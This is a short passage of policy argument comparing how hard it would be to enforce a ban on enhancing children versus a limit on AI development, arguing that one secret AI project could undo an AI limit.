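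A ban on enhancing children could tolerate a good deal of cheating. If one family in a thousand broke it, those children would have a small advantage over their classmates and no power to overturn the ban. One secret AI project, however, might be enough to end a limit on AI. A ban on enhancement can therefore work with a much lower chance of detecting violations than a limit on AI would need.

Unequal limits would also lead some people to demand enhancement to keep up with AI, and a government that had adopted OpenAI's proposed limit would have a reason to agree. Implants would be especially hard to forbid because surgeons would already be giving similar devices to patients.
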